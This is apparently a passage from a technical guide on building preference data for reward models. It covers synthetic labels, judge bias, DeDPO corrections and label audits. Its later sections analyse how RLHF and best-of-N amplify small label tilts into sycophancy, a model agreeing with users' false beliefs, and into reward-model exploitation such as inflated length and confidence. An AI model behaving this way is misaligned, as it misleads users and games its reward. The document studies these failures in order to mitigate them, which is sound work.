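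The resulting reward model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8%. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the seed data had brought no improvement.

In a smaller experiment covering the first round, Liu and colleagues measured what each kind of curation contributed. Filtering by language models alone improved the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, and showing the models similar gold pairs added another 0.9 points. Human curation improved the score by 2.3 points. Human labels added 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and 3.2 points when they had guidelines and tools.

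The automatic stage puts minority preferences at risk. It keeps a pair if the reward model rates the existing label as more likely right than wrong, and sends the rest to language models to be judged again. If the reward model rated a religious user's choice at 20%, the language models would judge that pair again and might reverse its label. Liu and colleagues found that training on discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average benchmark score further, to 88.6%. Many of the original labels were presumably mistakes, but some may have reflected different tastes, and the benchmarks cannot distinguish the two.

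*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) trains a judge model without human preference labels. The researchers took 20,582 real user requests that called for reasoning and had a language model answer each one. The model then wrote a similar but different request and answered that instead. The second answer should be a worse response to the original request, so they labelled the first as better. A judge model wrote up to 15 assessments of each pair, and they trained it on one that matched this label. After five rounds, Llama 3 70B had improved from 75.4% to 88.3% on RewardBench. The same model trained as a judge on about 10,000 human-labelled examples reached 85.6%, or 87.0% after repeated rounds.

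Synthetic preferences therefore beat human ones in a like-for-like test. But another group had used the same human labels to train a model that gives scores without writing an assessment, and it reached 88.8%, so the best result from the human data was slightly higher than the synthetic one.

The gain was also much smaller on MT-Bench, where the judge's verdicts matched human ones 77.8% of the time before training and 78.9% after. That fits the way the pairs were made. An answer to the wrong question is worse for everyone, so a judge trained on such pairs learns to notice whether an answer fits the request, but it can't learn from them that some mourners want a prayer. Results also varied with the requests used to build the pairs. Reasoning requests raised the Chat Hard score by 12 points, while safety, maths or coding material left it unchanged or lowered it by about 3 points.

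### Judges that favour related models

When candidates come from several models, a judge may prefer those written by models related to it, a bias that *Preference Leakage* measured. The preference labels then contain this bias. Suppose two models write equally good answers, and a judge related to the first chooses that model's answer in 60% of pairs. A reward model trained on these labels learns to score the first model's style higher by log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4 points. More labels from the same judge would make this estimate more precise without removing the bias.

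In self-labelling, the labeller and the model being trained are the same model, which is the closest relationship possible. Kim and colleagues tested a version that labelled whichever answer the model gave a higher probability as the preferred one, which amounts to favouring the model's own habits. After one further round of training, the adjusted win rate was 12.8%, compared with 15.1% when they divided each answer's probability by its probability under the starting model, as in step 3. This division removes the habits the model had before preference training, but not the ones it has picked up since.

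A developer can reduce the problem by choosing a judge from a different model family than any of the candidates, or by generating all the candidates with one model so that the judge is equally related to each. Negatively correlated sampling from a single model also has this advantage.

### Using a few human labels to correct many synthetic ones

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, treat the judge's bias as something to measure and subtract. Their training loss is

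average loss on all pairs, with synthetic labels + average of (loss with human label − loss with synthetic label) on the human-labelled pairs.

This has the same form as prediction-powered inference, which corrects an estimate by the model's average error on a small trusted set. Suppose a judge prefers the secular answer in 97% of the charity's pairs. On the pairs that users have also labelled, the judge prefers it 97% of the time and the users 90%. The second term subtracts this 7-point difference. If the synthetic labels are right, the correction is zero and every pair counts as much as a human-labelled one, while the influence of worthless labels cancels out on average, leaving only the human labels.

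Pham and colleagues ran their experiments on image generators. They started with 5,000 human-labeled pairs of pictures, kept 1,250 of the labels, and replaced the other 3,750 with labels from Qwen, a vision-language model. The table gives PickScore, an automatic estimate of how much people would like the generators' pictures.

| Labels used in training | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
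|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 synthetic, simply mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| The same, with the correction | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

For the older generator, mixing in uncorrected synthetic labels was slightly worse than leaving them out. The correction helped most when the labels were bad. With labels from CLIP, an older model whose choices matched people's on only about half the pairs, the score was 21.46 without the correction and 21.90 with it. On a second dataset the differences were much smaller, and simple mixing was 0.03 ahead for the older generator. Pham and colleagues give no error bars, and they evaluate the pictures with automatic scores and a Gemini model as judge, so the evidence that people would prefer them is indirect.

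The correction depends on two conditions that a developer can easily break. First, the judge must not have been trained on the human labels used to correct it. If it has, it will reproduce them, the difference between its labels and the human ones will be close to zero, and its mistakes elsewhere will go uncorrected. This makes the method a poor match for self-labelling. Second, as in prediction-powered inference, the human-labelled sample must represent the target, and here the people who do the labelling must be representative too. If they were the charity's staff, the method would correct the judge towards the staff's preferences.

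Human labels allow at best a rough correction for small groups. Out of 1,250 labels, about 125 would come from religious users, enough to estimate a percentage to within about 9 points. Even with a perfect correction, a model that gives everyone the same answer can't satisfy both religious users and the rest.

### Checking the expanded pairs

Preference pairs need some checks that other generated examples don't. The first is to show the judge each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, and accept its verdict only if it prefers the same answer both times. Wang and colleagues tested their trained judge this way on human-labelled pairs. It was right 71.0% of the time on average, but right in both orders for only 60.6% of pairs. For about 21% of pairs, it was right in one order and wrong in the other. It did almost equally well whether the better answer came first or second, so comparing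 its average accuracy in those two cases would not have revealed this inconsistency. Some of the changes may be due to random sampling in the judge's assessments, and repeating the test in the same order would show how many.

Length needs a separate check. The developer can count how often the longer answer wins in the human seeds and in the generated labels. If it wins 55% of the time in the seeds and 70% in the generated labels, the labelling has added a preference for length. Measuring agreement with people only on pairs whose answers differ by less than, say, 10% in length then shows how well the labels match human preferences apart from length. Other features of style need similar checks. One of the earlier reward models that Liu and colleagues tested chose the better answer 88.9% of the time when the style also favoured it, but 42.1% when the worse answer had the more elaborate style.

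Next, people should relabel a random sample of pairs, including some that the filter rejected, without seeing the generated label, the name of the model that wrote each answer or one another's choices. Two people should judge each pair, because how often they agree with each other is the standard for the generated labels. If they agree on 75% of pairs, a judge that agrees with them on 75% is doing about as well as another person would. For factual questions, relabellers need the tools that made such a difference in the Skywork project. Written guidelines on what makes a good answer are riskier for questions of taste, because people can end up following them instead of their own preferences, which are what the developer wants to measure.

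The last check is to report agreement separately for each group of annotators. The figures here are invented for the charity.

| | Share of users | Agreement with seed-only model | Agreement after expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want secular comfort | 90% | 80% | 84% |
| Want religious comfort | 10% | 45% | 30% |
| All users | 100% | 76.5% | 78.6% |

The overall figure improves by 2 points but falls by 15 for religious users. To detect a drop of that size reliably, the charity needs about 160 pairs labelled by religious users for each version of the model. Adding annotators at random is a slow way to get these labels, since a panel of ten would include no religious users 35% of the time. The charity should recruit religious users directly, and ask people what they want instead of inferring it from age or nationality. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, each of the five countries had substantial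 numbers of people on both sides of both scales.

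## Preventing preference training from enlarging a small bias

Training an assistant on preference pairs can turn a slight bias in the labels into a common behaviour. Researchers have studied this most closely for sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Suppose a tenant asks the advice service's assistant, "My boiler is broken, so I can stop paying rent, right?" The assistant could agree, or it could correct the tenant by warning that withholding rent can lead to eviction. If labellers choose the agreeing answer slightly more often than the correcting one, the trained assistant may agree far more often than it did before.

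### From labels to answers

The formula that reward models use to turn a gap between two scores into a probability is the Bradley–Terry model. Solving it for the gap gives

gap = ln(share preferring the first answer / share preferring the second).

If labellers prefer agreeing answers 60% to 40%, the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41 points.

The developer then trains the language model to score highly without moving too far from the base model, which here means the model before preference training. The quantity to maximise is

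average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the base model.

The penalty discourages the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. In the convention of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a larger β means a weaker penalty and therefore stronger optimisation. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Many other papers use β for the penalty itself, which reverses its meaning.) At the exact optimum,

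new probability ∝ base probability × e^(β × reward).

For simplicity, we assume that all agreeing answers get the same score and all correcting answers get a score ln 1.5 lower. Training then multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by 1.5^β. In the table, the base model agrees 20% of the time.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Agreeing answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
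| 2 | 2.25 | 36% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 66% |
| 10 | 58 | 94% |

The labels are the same in every row. As with labels from a biased judge, adding more with the same tilt would not help.

### When a behaviour becomes more common

Shapira and colleagues prove a general rule for this kind of training. Let g be 1 if an answer shows some behaviour and 0 if it does not. Then

change in the rate of g = covariance of g with e^(β × reward) / average of e^(β × reward),

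where both are calculated over the base model's answers. The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive. In the example with β = 1, setting the lower score to zero makes e^(β × reward) equal to 1.5 for agreeing answers and 1 for the others, with an average of 1.1. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.08, and 0.08 / 1.1 is the rise of 7 percentage points in the table.

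The base model's own uncertainty also matters. If it almost never agrees with a particular false belief, training has few agreeing answers to favour.

When optimisation is weak, a behaviour becomes more common whenever answers that show it have a higher average reward than answers that don't. Its rate rises by roughly β × rate × (1 − rate) × gap, where gap is the difference between the two averages. In the example, this gives 6.5 points at β = 1.

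Strong optimisation can reverse the change in agreement because it gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of correcting answers score 0 and the other 1% score 3. At β = 1, agreement rises from 20% to 36%. At β = 3, it falls to 6%, because the few corrections that score 3 outweigh all the other answers. A few very high-scoring agreeing answers could have the opposite effect, so a test at low optimisation strength may not predict the result at high strength.

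A developer can also use a reward model without training on its scores, by sampling N answers and returning the one with the highest score. For this method, called best-of-N,

change in the rate of g = N × covariance of g with U^(N−1),

where U is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. Only the ranking matters. If every agreeing answer scores slightly higher than every correcting one, best-of-N returns an agreeing answer whenever the sample contains one. That happens 59% of the time with four samples and 97% with sixteen, and a 51–49 split in the labels would do as much harm as 60–40. Real scores overlap, so a small gap usually has a smaller effect.

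Counting how often agreeing answers win is not a reliable way to check the labels. The average of ln(share for the agreeing answer / share against it), taken over pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer, determines the average reward gap. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, but the other 10% are dangerous and win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers still win 54% of comparisons overall, yet their average reward is 0.09 points lower than that of the corrections.

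This calculation is exact only if the Bradley–Terry model fits people's preferences. Shapira and colleagues show that the direction still holds if the tilt is large enough compared with the model's errors. For example, if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a tilt of 0.41 is large enough to guarantee the direction when the average error is 3 percentage points, but not when it is 4.

### Experiments on sycophancy

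Shapira and colleagues tested three open reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on factual questions from SycophancyEval, a collection of prompts that pressure a model to agree. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer but said they were unsure. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer by asking, "Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers.

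The agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged the answer. When the researchers then applied best-of-N to a different language model, sycophancy rose with N on prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average score and fell on the others. That model was also more sycophantic after training with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

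The best-of-N result is partly circular, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the answers. The 30% to 40% figure may also partly reflect a preference for style, because the agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions and the researchers did not control for length or how encouraging the answers sounded.

All three reward models were trained on human comparisons. The theorems take the preference probabilities as given, so the mathematics is the same whether people or models supplied the labels. Applying the result to synthetic labels is still an inference that holds only if those labels have the same tilt. Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback based on written rules or on models could avoid annotators' biases. A developer can check a judge model by showing it pairs in which one answer agrees with a false belief and the other corrects it, then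 calculating the average tilt.

People and models seem to have similar formatting preferences. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all strongly favoured features such as lists, links, bold text and emojis, so replacing the human labellers with a judge model would not remove this bias. Biased data making up less than 1% of the total was enough to give a reward model a significant bias, which both best-of-N and repeated DPO then exploited.

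### Longer answers and stronger opinions

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) measured how such preferences change a model's writing. They used reward models to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on those pairs.

They also tested a correction to the reward models. They looked for neurons whose activity tracked one of five surface features: length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks and words repeated from the prompt. They then held those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values. A simpler alternative subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for each character in the answer. The table gives averages per answer on MT-Bench, counting two bold markers for each bold phrase.

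| Reward model used for labelling | Characters | Paragraph breaks | Bold markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 1,323 | 7.8 | 14.8 |
| GRM, standard | 1,538 | 8.6 | 21.2 |
| GRM, neurons corrected | 1,511 | 7.9 | 20.1 |
| GRM, length penalty | 1,194 | 7.6 | 18.3 |
| FsfairX, standard | 1,612 | 7.9 | 18.6 |
| FsfairX, neurons corrected | 1,611 | 7.9 | 18.4 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 1,346 | 6.7 | 15.3 |

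With GRM, the correction removed nearly all the growth in paragraph breaks but only about an eighth of the growth in length and a sixth of the growth in bold markers. With FsfairX, it changed almost nothing, perhaps because the tuning procedure selected far fewer of FsfairX's neurons. The length penalty overcorrected with GRM. The longer answer won 55% of GRM's pairs before the penalty but only 26% after it, and the trained model wrote shorter answers than before training. The model also used more exclamation marks, 0.66 per answer compared with 0.50 under standard GRM.

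Results from a third reward model, with 70 billion parameters, show that counting how often the longer answer wins is not enough. The model scored the longer answer higher in only 51% of pairs, yet Gemma 2 wrote its longest answers, averaging 1,669 characters, after training on that model's labels. When the longer answer won, it may have been much longer than the other, or DPO itself may have lengthened Gemma 2's answers.

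Training can also amplify imbalances of opinion. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports an experiment in which Liu, Xu and colleagues trained three language models on survey questions that divided two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They varied the share of answers that matched the first group's majority view from 0% to 100%. On the questions covered in training, the models sided with the better-represented group more often than the data did, by an average of 5.5 to 14.2 percentage points depending on the model and the pair of groups. With an excess of 10 points, a model trained on data that sided with Democrats 70% of the time would do so 80% of the time.

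On questions not covered in training, the models usually leaned less than the data. The effect on covered questions appeared after training on demonstrations alone, so it does not require a reward model, and the covariance rule can't fully explain it. The effect was weakest when training ended with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Having the models reason before answering kept them much closer to the proportions in the data.

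Generated data can also carry a preference without expressing any opinion, so a filter that removes opinionated text would not catch it. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite leanings answer maths problems, exam questions and pronoun puzzles, then trained smaller models on those answers. In every combination they tested, the smaller models' opinions came to differ in the same direction as their teachers' did.

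### Auditing for shifts in raters' state

Raters' working conditions may also bias their labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters who spend long periods reading distressing material may begin to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support.

If strain affects 20% of the labels and raises the preference for such answers by 15 percentage points, the overall preference rises by 3 points. A rise from 50% to 53%, for example, creates a reward gap of 0.12. Under the same simplifying assumptions, training at β = 5 would raise the share of such answers from 20% to 31%.

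If all the raters worked under the same strain, agreement between them would not reveal the problem. Correlation between raters also makes the shift harder to measure without making it smaller. In an example by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, it reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 48.

The proposed audit would check finished models for traces of the shift. It uses 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions, and collects at least five answers to each prompt from every model. Researchers would then measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings and the balance between validating and suggesting help. If the hypothesis is right, the unusual pattern will be strongest on the distressing prompts, whereas general training for a warm tone should affect answers to all prompts similarly.

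The audit has no results yet. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot on three successive versions of one open model, Tulu 3 8B, to test whether the measurements are reliable. They have no data on raters' working conditions, and the evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation. Even a positive result would not show that strain caused the pattern, because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3 and the pattern could have come from a model judge. To test the cause, researchers would need raters' work histories or a controlled experiment.

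### Where the remedies act

A developer can change the labels, the reward model, the strength of optimisation or the reward itself. The table shows each remedy applied to the advice service's assistant at β = 5. The sizes of the changes are invented.

| Remedy | Agreeing answers |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| Labels: reduce the tilt from 60–40 to 55–45 | 41% |
| Reward model: remove three quarters of the gap | 29% |
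| Optimisation: reduce β from 5 to 1 | 27% |
| Penalty: subtract ln 1.5 from every agreeing answer | 20% |
| The same penalty, but the detector misses 30% of agreeing answers | 43% |

Correcting the labels helps regardless of which training method follows. One way is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in a feature such as length. Training on a tie pulls the reward model's scores for the two answers together, so the model learns to give the feature no reward. Developers can usually train on only some of the ties, so *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) chooses those expected to reduce reliance on the feature most.

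Another option is to have people label answers only to prompts they did not write. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that people favour agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts, because they may hold the mistaken belief the prompt expresses.

Balancing the labels before training is safer than trying to reverse a bias afterwards. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a second round of training on roughly balanced demonstrations removed an existing preference, but DPO on balanced data left most of it in place. Some training sequences that included GRPO could not restore balance, whatever mixture of opinions was used.

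When relabelling is too expensive, the reward model can be changed instead. The neuron correction needs no retraining, but its effect on style varied widely. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead trains the reward model to be robust. That model's scores for maths answers barely changed with length, but a language model trained against it might still exploit some other feature.

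Reducing β or N doesn't require knowing what the bias is, but it weakens everything the model learns from the labels, including useful preferences. Suppose labellers prefer a clear answer to an unclear one 80% of the time, and the base model writes clearly half the time. Under the same assumptions, training raises the share of clear answers to 99.9% at β = 5 but only to 80% at β = 1.

A penalty can target one behaviour. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change that stops agreement with false beliefs from rising above the base model's rate. It subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every agreeing answer to a prompt that contains a false belief:

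penalty = (1/β) × ln(average of e^(β × reward) for agreeing answers / the same average for correcting answers),

or zero if this is negative. In the advice service's example it equals ln 1.5 at any β and brings the rate back to 20%. It doesn't remove the sycophancy that the base model already had. The result is theoretical, although Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

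The penalty requires a detector for agreement and a way to recognise false beliefs during training. The last row of the table shows what happens if the detector misses softly worded agreement. That wording keeps its full reward advantage, so training shifts towards it. The detector would then miss about three quarters of the agreeing answers.

Even a penalty on something easy to measure can have side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with GRPO and Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, with and without a length penalty. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on the open-ended factual questions in TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original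 levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues attribute it to optimisation shifting from length to confidence, since a shorter answer has less room for hedging. Sycophancy and scores on a multiple-choice exam did not change significantly, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these effects.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish a remedy that works from one that overcorrects or moves the bias to another feature, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. This is because the effect of training depends on what the base model tends to write. None of the 30 published remedies they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out these failures. They recommend applying the corrected reward to at least two different base models, through best-of-N or a short training run, and measuring length,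 confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the resulting answers.
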